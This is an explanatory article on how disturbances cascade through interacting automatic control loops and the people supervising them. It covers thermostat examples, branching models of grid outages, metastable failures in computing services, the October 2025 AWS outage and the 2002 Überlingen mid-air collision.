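# Cascading disturbances in automated systems, and why operators must coordinate across control loops

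## Control loops, disturbances and the people who supervise them

A cascading disturbance is a series of upsets in an automated system, each of which helps cause the next. Power grids, air traffic networks, cloud computing services and fleets of driverless taxis all depend on many automatic controllers acting on one connected system, and a controller that correctly follows its own rule can still disturb the others. On 28 April 2025, a sequence of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The people who supervise such systems rarely work the equipment by hand, and instead set targets, watch, and intervene when something looks wrong. Whether intervening helps depends a good deal on how much they know about the controllers connected to their own.

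### One loop, then two

The basic unit of an automated system is the control loop, in which a sensor, a controller and an actuator together keep one quantity near a target. In a room with an electric radiator and a thermostat, the sensor measures the air temperature, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the loop's target value), and the actuator, here a switch, turns the radiator on or off. The sensor then measures the resulting change in temperature, which closes the loop. Control loops are an old idea. Hollnagel (2024), a safety researcher, recalls that an operator had to regulate the flow of steam into an engine by hand until James Watt introduced his centrifugal governor in 1788.

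Every loop also has a delay. Suppose the thermostat switches the radiator on at 20°C and off at 21°C. The radiator is still hot when it switches off, so the room keeps warming, perhaps to nearly 22°C, before it starts to cool. This happens even when every part is working, because the controller acts on slightly old information. Longer delays usually cause wider swings.

Now somebody who dislikes stuffy rooms fits a motorised window vent that opens above 21.5°C and closes below 20.5°C. In winter, the radiator overshoots, and the vent opens and lets in cold air. The vent's motor is slow, so the room is below 20°C by the time the vent has closed, and the radiator comes on again. The cycle repeats and heat keeps escaping outdoors, even though both devices work as their makers intended.

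The resident, who knows about thermostats, feels the draught and turns the setpoint up to 23°C. That would be right in a room with one control loop, but here the vent opens each time the temperature gets near 23°C, so the radiator never switches off and the room never reaches the setpoint.

In the standard vocabulary, a disturbance is any change that pushes a controlled quantity away from its setpoint, whether or not anything is broken. The cold air entering the room is a disturbance. A fault is the original defect or failure that starts the trouble. The room has had none so far, but a vent rusted open would be one. A coupling is a link through which the state of one part changes the state of another, such as the air in the room. Loop interaction is the effect of one control loop's action on the quantity that another loop controls. Here, the radiator and vent loops each affect the quantity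 the other controls.

The radiator draws 10 amps from a circuit with a 16-amp breaker, which leaves a margin of 6 amps. Margin is the distance between the present state and the limit at which equipment disconnects or control is lost. When the radiator cycled, it was often off while someone made breakfast. Now it runs all the time, so using a kettle and a toaster together takes the circuit well past its limit. The breaker trips and keeps the wiring from burning. A breaker is a form of automatic protection, the general name for devices or rules that disconnect, pause or shed something without a person's approval.

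The vent's motor is on the same circuit, so the vent is stuck open and cold air spreads through the doorway. The radiator in the next room starts to run continuously too. It shares a second circuit with other appliances, and that breaker soon trips as well. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each disturbance or disconnection helps cause the next. Some links in a cascade are faster than others. The motor lost power the instant the first breaker opened, but cold air takes minutes to spread from room to room, and warm walls absorb some of the cold. Coupling is tight when the effect is fast and little slack absorbs it.

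### Cascade control is something else

Engineers also use the word "cascade" for a deliberate design, as distinct from the unplanned failure pattern described in the previous paragraphs. In cascade control, one controller sets another controller's target. In a house with hot-water radiators, for example, an outer controller might measure the room temperature and set a target for the hot-water flow, while an inner controller adjusts the valve until the flow matches that target. If the water pressure drops, the inner loop corrects the flow before the room cools.

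Cascade control brings little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster than the outer one, according to *Module 5 : Other control strategies*, a lecture from NPTEL, India's national programme of online engineering courses. Engineers therefore tune the inner loop first and then design the outer loop around its behaviour. If the difference in speed is large enough, they can design the outer controller as if the inner loop responded instantly.

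*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), a long review of industrial practice, lists cascade control among the standard elements from which industry builds its control systems. Skogestad divides these systems vertically, with loops stacked in layers like the room temperature and the water flow, and horizontally, with loops side by side like the radiator and the vent. He defends building from simple elements partly because it lets engineers control complex processes with only limited information. That is a strength, but it also means that a plant can run for years without anyone needing to understand all of it, which becomes a problem when the elements begin to disturb one another.

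### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, people set goals for automatic controllers, monitor them and step in when needed. A 1983 workshop of nine experts did much to shape the term. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) edited its report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, for the US National Research Council. In the report's strict definition, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators, while one or more human operators set its initial conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

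The workshop described the human side as a cycle of five steps:

1. plan what the automation should do;
2. instruct the computer;
3. monitor the result, with small adjustments to setpoints;
4. intervene when the automatic controller is not coping;
5. learn from the experience, for the sake of the next plan.

The cycle also contains feedback loops. Monitoring and adjusting affect each other with almost no delay, intervening leads back to instructing after a longer delay, and learning changes planning only after an even longer one. In *Automation*, a short later essay, Sheridan makes diagnosing a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because an operator, like the resident with the thermostat, can notice trouble and act promptly but be wrong about where it comes from.

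Two of the workshop's observations matter a great deal for cascades. The first is that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and might be unable to take it all in even with full access to the data. The second is that in a layered system, activity in one layer is only loosely connected to activity in the others, so someone watching one layer loses sight of the rest. Sheridan and Hennessy call this separation efficient in normal operation, but warn that in abnormal operation it can make the state of the system very hard to assess. Both observations are the considered judgements of experts, and the report gives no measurements to support them.

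### Loops inside loops

Aviation offers a clear example of loops nested by speed. Etienne Tarnowski, an Airbus test pilot, described "four loops of automation". *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) gives each loop a time constant, which is roughly the time the loop needs to make most of its correction.

| Loop | What it controls | Time constant (Boy) |
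|---|---|---|
| Flight control | motion around the aircraft's centre of gravity | about 500 milliseconds |
| Guidance | several flight parameters together, such as heading, speed and rate of climb | about 15 seconds |
| Navigation | progress along the flight plan | about 1 minute |
| Air traffic management | the aircraft's path among other traffic | about 10 minutes |

The slowest loop is about 1,200 times slower than the fastest, but the steps between them are uneven. Guidance is thirty times slower than flight control, navigation is four times slower than guidance, and the slowest loop is ten times slower than navigation. Boy gives round figures without deriving them, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

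Boy and Tarnowski also define the first loop differently. For Boy, it is an autopilot that regulates one parameter at a time. In Tarnowski's 2008 congress paper, *Overview of Potential Evolutions of Technologies Applied in Commercial Transport Airplanes*, the first loop contains the fly-by-wire computers, which turn the pilot's stick movements into deflections of the control surfaces, and the autopilot belongs to the second loop. His version is easier to follow through a whole manoeuvre. The flight management computer works out the next leg of the route, the autopilot turns the aircraft onto the required heading, and the fly-by-wire computers move the ailerons. Each loop supplies the target for the faster one inside it, much as in cascade control. The fourth loop, in which ground computers would send air traffic clearances straight to the aircraft's systems by data link, was still a plan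 in 2008.

Boy says that automation changed the pilot's job from steering the aircraft to managing the systems that steer it. He adds that the industry did not see this change when the highly automated Airbus A320 arrived in the late 1980s, because each new layer of automation had looked like a small step.

Tarnowski divides the states of an aircraft into green (normal), amber (a growing risk) and red (outside safe limits). The automatic systems hold the aircraft in the green, and if it drifts into the amber they give a caution and work to bring it back. In the red, the autopilot and autothrust give a warning and disconnect, and the pilot has to fly. Tarnowski thinks this is right because he believes only a person can decide how best to recover. But it means the pilot takes over after the margin has gone, when, by his own description, the aircraft behaves suddenly and unexpectedly.

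His loops sort machinery by speed. The extended control model, which Hollnagel and his colleague David Woods published in 2005, sorts activity instead, and treats the crew and the automation as one unit. It has four layers, all active at the same time:

- *Tracking* is the moment-to-moment work, such as small adjustments of speed.
- *Regulating* sets the values that tracking has to hold, for example a lower speed ahead of a turn.
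- *Monitoring* covers the plan: where the aircraft is going, how it will get there, and whether it is on course to do so.
- *Targeting* sets the overall goal, such as the choice of destination, and revises it.

Goals pass down through the layers and feedback passes up. Either a person or a machine can do a layer's work, and the work can move from one to the other. When an autopilot fails, the pilot takes over tracking and has less attention for the other layers, which continue to operate.

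*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to twelve airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator. During an abandoned landing, the autopilot stopped following the commanded heading, and then a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts scored each crew on seven expected actions for managing the engines. One crew, which kept alternating between evaluation and action and finished with a recap, completed five of the seven. Another discussed the problem at length, did little, and completed two. Crews that moved often between the model's layers tended to score better, while weaker crews made plans they didn't carry out or failed to update their plans after noticing things at the controls.

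The pattern is no more than suggestive. Woltjer and colleagues chose the nine crews in this comparison from near the two ends of the experts' scores, which makes any contrast look sharper. Even so, the crews fit the pattern only loosely. One crew that acted quickly with little discussion completed four of the seven actions, as many as a crew that worked carefully and methodically.

Hollnagel places the operator's loop, whether in a cockpit or a control room, inside those of local supervision, management and the government regulator. Feedback in these outer loops can take months or years to arrive and is filtered several times on the way. He points out that human performance gets worse when feedback is late, so the people who write the rules are in a poor position to learn whether the rules work.

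### The claim, and two rival answers

Hollnagel also cites a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The resident adjusting her thermostat had a good model of the radiator, but she was regulating the radiator, the vent and the wiring together, and she had no model of that combined system. Applying the theorem to her case gives the claim to be tested here, that a person who understands one loop well can still make the whole system worse. The theorem and the simplified house example make this claim plausible, but they cannot show how often it holds in a real control room or how much damage results when it does.

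If it does hold, there are two broad remedies. One is better human coordination, in which the people who run different loops tell each other what they see and agree on what to do before acting. The other is faster automatic protection, which disconnects, pauses or sheds equipment before a person could understand the problem.

Both ideas had already come up at the 1983 workshop. Its experts reported a general belief that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor handled unusual circumstances far better than any automatic optimiser, partly because nobody could write down the right criteria and equations for them in advance. In extreme abnormalities at nuclear plants, according to the same passage, electronic triggers started the emergency safeguards and operators took over the follow-up.

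## How a disturbance spreads from one system to the next

In the house with the radiator and the vent, the disturbance spread through the air, a shared circuit and an open doorway. In larger systems, it can spread in more ways. The route matters to anyone who has to intervene because it determines how soon the next part will go wrong and what would stop it. For instance, closing a valve stops the flow of hot liquid but not the spread of a wrong reading.

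### Five routes

Physical flow is the easiest route to picture. Material, heat or electricity leaves one unit and enters the next, and any irregularity goes with it. In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor sends hot liquid through a cooler to a distillation column. If the cooling pump slows down, the liquid reaches the column ten degrees too hot. More of it boils, the pressure climbs, and a relief valve opens, even though the column itself has no fault. The disturbance takes a few minutes to reach the column only because the pipe and the cooler hold a lot of liquid, and this kind of slack makes a coupling loose.

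Power grids leave much less time to respond. On 18 May 2025, several transformers in North Macedonia disconnected because the voltage was too high. According to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, their loss weakened the system until the country's transmission networks separated, and nearly 79% of the load lost power. Rising voltage had also driven the much larger blackout in Spain and Portugal three weeks earlier. According to EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, generators disconnected during that event and the voltage rose further.

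When a unit drops out, its load often moves to the remaining units. According to Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of guidance on running large online services, overload is the most common cause of cascading failures. Suppose ten servers share 850 requests per second and each can handle 100, leaving each a margin of 15. If one fails, the other nine take about 94 each, which is within their limit but uses up more than 60% of each server's margin. If a second fails, the remaining eight face 106 each and all exceed their limit at once. Automatic protection can also spread an overload, since a breaker that disconnects an overloaded power line protects that line but shifts its power onto the neighbouring ones.

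Systems that depend on the same resource can also fail together, even if no disturbance passes between them. In October 2025, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. Within minutes, customers had trouble signing in, starting software and filing support cases. Some of the dependence was accidental. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes a defect in Redshift, its data warehouse service, that made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia for customers everywhere. For an hour and a half, Redshift customers worldwide could not run queries with one type of login.

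A component that passes on bad data as if it were good can do more damage than one that stops. During the same outage, AWS's Support Center switched over to another region, as its designers had planned. It relied on a subsystem that held account data, which the designers had set it to skip if requests to that subsystem failed. But the subsystem answered the requests with invalid data, so the Support Center did not skip it and locked legitimate users out for almost three hours.

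An app that gets no reply within a few seconds usually resends its request. This is sensible if the reply was lost, but if the service is slow because it is overloaded, each retry adds to the overload, and slower replies cause more retries. People do the same when they keep redialling a busy number.

### How far a cascade runs

The simplest mathematics ignores the route and counts failures. Suppose a storm or a bad software update knocks out *n* components at once, and each failure causes *r* more on average. The initial *n* failures cause *nr* others, those cause *nr*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the series adds up to a finite expected total:

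*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n*/(1 − *r*)

| *r* | Expected total | Expected total if *r* rises by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*n* | 2.08*n* |
| 0.9 | 10*n* | 12.5*n* |
| 0.95 | 20*n* | 33.3*n* |

The same small rise in *r* hardly matters at 0.5 but adds two-thirds to the total at 0.95. Margin matters because it largely determines *r*. If each outage in a grid pushes extra power onto ten other lines, and each of those has a 5% chance of disconnecting as a result, *r* is 0.5. If a hot afternoon reduces what the lines can carry and the chance rises to 5.5%, the expected total grows from 2*n* to about 2.2*n*. If the chance was already 9%, the same rise of half a percentage point doubles the total, from 10*n* to 20*n*. In either case, an operator watching one line would struggle to notice the change in its chance of disconnecting.

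The formula no longer applies when *r* is 1 or more. A cascade may still die out by chance, but on average each generation is at least as large as the one before, and the cascade can continue until the system runs out of components.

Individual cascades also vary widely around the average. The usual model is a Galton–Watson branching process, in which each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, with mean *r*. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events, and *r* is 0.9, then about 41% of cascades that begin with one failure stop there. Nearly two-thirds involve three failures or fewer. The expected total is still ten, because a small number of cascades are very long. A grid could therefore run for years with *r* close to 1 and still have a reassuring operating record.

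Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, has spent much of his career fitting this model to real outages. Utilities log when each transmission line goes out, but usually not which outage caused which, so analysts use timing to group outages into cascades and each cascade into generations. They then pool many cascades and estimate *r* as the number of outages that count as children divided by the number that count as possible parents. In an invented cascade of four outages, then two, then one, three of the seven are children and all seven could have been parents, so *r* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Putting that back into the formula gives 4/(1 − 3/7) = 7, which matches the total number of outages.

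*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) estimated average propagation from nine years of outages on a grid of about 200 lines, then used the estimate to predict how the total number of outages would vary. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) found the model consistent with the utility data it used. A real grid has a limited number of lines, so *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) adapted the estimate to cascades that reach a maximum size. The value of *r* can also change during a cascade, and *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) studied how the total number of outages depends on propagation as a cascade proceeds.

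Matching the totals doesn't establish how a disturbance spreads, because different mechanisms can produce similar totals. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, found that bad weather significantly raises outage rates and interacts with cascading. If one storm brings down two lines a few minutes apart, a method based on timing can wrongly classify the first outage as the cause of the second.

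The branching model also leaves out the grid's layout. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, by Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2016), shows how to reconstruct that layout from outage records and trace how cascades spread across it. Even a correct layout may be misleading, because outages spread to near neighbours in a graph of which lines affect which others, and that graph differs from the physical grid (*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, 2015).

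The simple model also leaves out other effects that matter to a control room. Every outage reroutes power, so the lines at risk after the fifth failure may not be the ones at risk after the first. Protection can also reverse the trend. Automatically disconnecting some customers relieves overloaded lines, but disconnecting too many can raise the voltage, and equipment that was at risk of crossing one limit is then at risk of crossing the opposite one.

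The third is the operators. An *r* estimated from past records already includes the effects of whatever people did on those days, good or bad, so it cannot show how the cascades would have gone if they had acted differently or spoken to each other sooner. The model is useful for estimating how close a grid is to a large cascade, but not for determining whether coordination helps.

Researchers also dispute how much propagation explains. Blackout sizes follow a Pareto law, in which most events are small and a few are enormous, and a branching process near *r* = 1 produces a similar pattern. Bert Zwart and his colleagues at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, have evidence that a main cause is the distribution of city sizes, which follows a similar law. A blackout that cuts power to a very large city is therefore very large itself. If they are right,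 a few huge blackouts don't by themselves prove that grids operate near the critical point, though propagation may still affect which city loses power.

Large cascades account for only part of the burden of blackouts. EEPower's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid* describes a 2023 study in the journal *Joule* of three decades of European blackouts and ten years of Italian ones. Low-impact events accounted for 81% of the recovery time from national outages and 62% of the recovery time from continental ones. The researchers also estimated that fixing problems within 13 hours could reduce the associated loss of power by 52%. The recovery-time figures don't show that cascades are a minor problem, because many small outages can account for most of the repair hours while one cascade accounts for most of the lost power.

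### Overloads that outlive their cause

In the branching model, a cascade with *r* below 1 always dies out, but some overloads persist even after their trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) provided a general framework for this pattern in computing, based on years of operating distributed systems. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper on his engineering blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

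Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, who wrote *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), gave a small example in a talk. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Then background work on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, replies come too late, and clients resend their requests until the load reaches 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 400 above it. User demand has not changed, but the retries keep the service overloaded, so replies stay late and clients keep retrying.

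The framework gives a system three states. In the stable state, it recovers from any temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, it works normally but a large enough trigger can tip it over. In the metastable failure state, it is permanently overloaded and does very little useful work. Huang and colleagues derived a boundary between the first two. If the feedback can multiply the load by at most *a* and divide the capacity by at most *b*, the system will always recover as long as its normal load is below

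capacity/(*a* × *b*)

In the example, retries doubled the load without changing capacity, so the boundary was 500, and a service carrying 700 was vulnerable all along. One real database cluster in the collection normally ran at 10% to 30% of capacity. After a severe trigger and a heavy wave of retries, it recovered unaided when the trigger was removed.

If a database can answer 300 requests per second, adding a cache, a fast temporary store that answers 90% of requests, lets the system handle 3,000. If the cache is lost at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. It may then be too overloaded to supply the answers that would refill the cache, so capacity stays low. Few organisations want to pay for enough idle equipment to prevent this. As Huang and colleagues point out, operators run systems in this vulnerable state on purpose, and in a complex system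 they have to guess how much vulnerability is safe.

Adding slack in the wrong place, such as a longer request queue, can prolong a disturbance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests per second for ten simulated minutes, then fell back to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later.

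Most of the difference comes from how long requests wait. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, three times as long as its client does, so the server spends its time answering requests that clients have already abandoned. Each original request can then lead to six attempts, turning 5 requests per second into as many as 30. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds, so its answer arrives in time. Isaacs and colleagues repeated the stuck case on production infrastructure, using a dummy service, and saw broadly comparable behaviour, although the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation.

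In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the overload in this account is a symptom. They think the underlying fault is a circle of interactions in which each component takes a step that would stabilise it if it were alone, but that destabilises another. In their retry model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. After a long enough surge, the server uses up its time on retries of requests it has already answered, while new ones wait behind them. Giving original requests priority over retries can remove the failure without adding capacity or turning clients away, so overload alone can't fully explain it. They also report that the number of active servers on a commercial gaming platform went up and down indefinitely. The radiator and the vent would fit their definition better than one based on overload.

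Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The researchers also judged at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to be metastable. One of these hit DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in September 2015 and also affected other services in the region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. Public reports cover mostly severe incidents and often leave out details, and the researchers had to judge borderline cases themselves. Their collection therefore shows that the pattern recurs at very different organisations, but it can't be used to estimate how common these failures are.

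### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 also began in DynamoDB. AWS wrote the detailed account, so the people with the best access to the evidence described the sequence of events and chose what to call the root cause.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines change so often that AWS automates the address records. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers, and regularly writes a new plan of addresses. A second program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. For resilience, AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate zones. On the night of 19 October, two of them collided:

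1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of those everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
4. The fast Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. That included the old plan now in force.

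At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the main address record for DynamoDB in the region became empty. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 am. Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

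Restoring DynamoDB set off the next problem, in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Software called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that EC2 runs on. It holds a lease on each machine and renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases slowly expired across the region. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

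At 2:25 am, the manager began to renew the leases all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each one that did went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the trigger was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it and moved cautiously to avoid causing further trouble. After several attempted fixes, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am, every machine had a lease again.

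That recovery created a backlog in the system that distributes network configurations, which new virtual servers need before they can communicate. The system had hours of changes to catch up on. By 6:21 am, it was delivering configurations late, so EC2 was starting servers that could not yet reach the network.

The health-checking system for AWS's network load balancers then put the new servers into service too early, and its checks sometimes failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Because the results alternated between failing and healthy, the automation repeatedly removed equipment from service and returned it. This extra work slowed the health-checking system and triggered automatic failover, which diverts traffic away from a whole zone. Connections failed where too little equipment remained to carry the load.

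Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, but engineers did not switch off automatic failover until 9:36 am. Switching it off brought all the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. For the four and a half hours until they switched it back on, failover would not have responded to a real loss of a zone. This was a reasonable risk because failover had been removing working equipment.

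Other teams also restrained their automation. Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, lost internal servers when automation terminated those that failed health checks, and EC2 could not supply enough replacements. Engineers throttled Lambda's background jobs to prioritize requests that someone was waiting on. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start, which left customers' databases unavailable in the middle of a modification. Engineers acted at 6:45 am to stop the backlog of replacements from growing, and finished restoring the affected databases at 4:05 am the next day.

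The race between the Enactors triggered the disruption, and AWS names it as the root cause. The main disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, nearly twelve of them after engineers had restored the DNS records. Huang and colleagues look for the root of a metastable failure in the behaviour of the whole system. By that standard, the lease queue could equally be called the root cause for the hours it kept EC2 down. By the time AWS published its summary, it had disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide and planned to fix the race before turning them back on.

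## When control loops act against each other

A defect started the Amazon outage, and automation that was working correctly prolonged it. Loops can also harm the system they share when nothing is defective, as the radiator and the window vent did. The harm depends partly on how strongly each loop affects the quantity that the other controls, which engineers have had a way to measure since 1966.

### Relative gain

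For example, two adjoining offices might be separated by a thin partition, each with a heater and a thermostat that can turn the heater up or down smoothly. In this example, one extra unit of power to a heater warms its own office by 2°C and the office next door by 1.5°C. A gain is how far a quantity eventually moves for each unit of change in an actuator, so the gain is 2 on each main path (from a heater to its own office) and 1.5 on each cross path (from a heater to the office next door).

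Suppose thermostat A adds one unit of power while thermostat B is switched off. Office A warms by 2°C and office B by 1.5°C. If thermostat B is on, it cuts its own heater by 0.75 units to cancel the 1.5°C rise in office B. That cut also lowers office A's temperature by 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125°C, so office A ends up only 0.875°C warmer.

Edgar Bristol, an engineer at the instrument maker Foxboro, proposed dividing the first result by the second. His relative gain is the effect of an actuator with the other loop off, divided by its effect when the other loop is on and holding its own quantity steady. Here it is 2/0.875, or about 2.3. For any pair of loops, the same number comes from the four gains:

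relative gain = 1/(1 − product of cross gains/product of main gains) = 1/(1 − 2.25/4) ≈ 2.3

A relative gain of 1 means the other loop makes no difference to the final result. Above 1, the other loop works against the first, and between 0 and 1 it helps.

The number matters to anyone who retunes a loop or switches one off. Suppose an engineer tunes thermostat A while thermostat B is running. Office A responds weakly, so she makes thermostat A act more forcefully. If a colleague later switches thermostat B off for maintenance, each adjustment by thermostat A will have 2.3 times the effect she tuned it for, and the temperature in office A may start to swing even though nobody has touched its controls. If she had tuned thermostat A with thermostat B off, it would have become sluggish when B came back on.

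Interaction also uses up the heaters' operating margin. To warm office A by 1°C while office B stays the same, heater A has to go up by 1.14 units and heater B down by 0.86. With thermostat B off, heater A would only have to go up by half a unit. If heater B is already near zero, it soon reaches zero and can't go lower, so thermostat B stops responding as if somebody had switched it off. Each additional unit from heater A then warms office A by 2°C instead of 0.875°C, and no switch or setting has changed to warn the operator.

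A negative relative gain is worse. Suppose an electrician connects each thermostat to the heater in the other office. The main gains are now 1.5 and the cross gains 2, so the relative gain is 1/(1 − 4/2.25), or about −1.3. A technician who tests one thermostat at a time would find nothing wrong, because turning up the heater next door warms the office a little. With both on, thermostat A turns up the heater in office B, thermostat B responds by turning down the heater in office A, and office A gets colder. Thermostat A then turns up the heater in office B even further.

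### Delay and similar speeds

Relative gain describes where the temperatures settle, not how they get there. Suppose both offices are 4°C too cold. Every ten minutes, each controller adjusts its heater to correct 60% of the error it measured ten minutes earlier, as if no other heater were contributing. If only one controller is active, its office overshoots the setpoint by 1.8°C, drops to 0.7°C below it and then settles. If both are active, the offices go from 4°C too cold to 4.4°C too warm, then 4.8°C too cold, then 5.3°C too warm. Engineers call this persistent swinging "hunting".

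When both offices are cold, both heaters go up together, and each office warms by 3.5°C for every unit of power instead of the 2°C its controller is designed for. By the time the readings show the overshoot, the next correction is already on its way. The relative gain of 2.3, which means that each thermostat weakens the other, applies when one office needs heat and the other doesn't.

Slowing one of the controllers would help. If controller B corrects only 6% of its error at each step, the swings die out, but office B takes hours to reach its setpoint. Cascade control also relies on loops running at different speeds. Hunting is most likely when two strongly coupled loops run at about the same speed, because neither has finished its correction before the other reacts to it.

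### Gaps, overlaps and outdated models

The thermostats control different quantities, but in many accidents two or more controllers, human or automatic, have authority over the same process. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains such cases in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, and her hazard analysis method, STPA, is based on the same account. In her account, every controller acts on a model of the process, which may be a few lines of code or a person's mental picture. A controller that follows its rules perfectly can still issue a harmful command if its model no longer matches the process, as happened when the DNS Enactor replaced a new plan with an old one.

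Several controllers can also fail together even when each is competent. At the boundary between two areas of responsibility, each controller may assume that the other will act, so neither does. Where responsibilities overlap, they may give opposite orders. Better training for either controller doesn't necessarily remove these problems, because they come from how the work is divided.

### Überlingen, 2002

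On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was a freighter with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Everyone on both aircraft died.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes under one controller in Zurich, and both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon they will come closest. If the time is too short, it gives the crew a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an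 order to descend.

The last 43 seconds went like this:

1. The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew, who were already starting down, heard the controller repeat his instruction and continued to descend.
4. TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster. Later, with eight seconds left, it told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.
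5. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The controller had the radar picture and the flight plans, but his screen did not show TCAS advisories, so he did not know that his instruction contradicted one. TCAS took frequent measurements of range and altitude but received no information about the controller's instructions, and it was designed on the assumption that both crews would follow its orders. When the Tupolev descended, the Boeing's TCAS responded to the shrinking gap by ordering a steeper descent. Only the Tupolev's crew had received orders from both the controller and TCAS. One of the pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

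This is the overlap Leveson describes, and the controller's outdated model of the situation made it worse. He believed he had solved the problem and turned to a second workstation, where he was handling another aircraft. The Boeing's crew radioed that they were in a TCAS descent, but he did not take it in. He was also working alone, with part of his conflict-warning system out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose system had given a warning about two minutes before the collision, could not reach him by telephone. The final report criticised his employer, Skyguide, more than any other party, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

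The same report found that the international rules on reacting to an advisory were ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) argued in its *Investigation Report* (2004) that the only workable procedure is for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and tell the controller afterwards. It warned that checking with the controller first might leave too little time for an avoidance manoeuvre, and added that TCAS only makes sense if crews everywhere follow its advisories.

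The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures accordingly in late 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew says the manoeuvre is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advisories when both aircraft move in the same direction.

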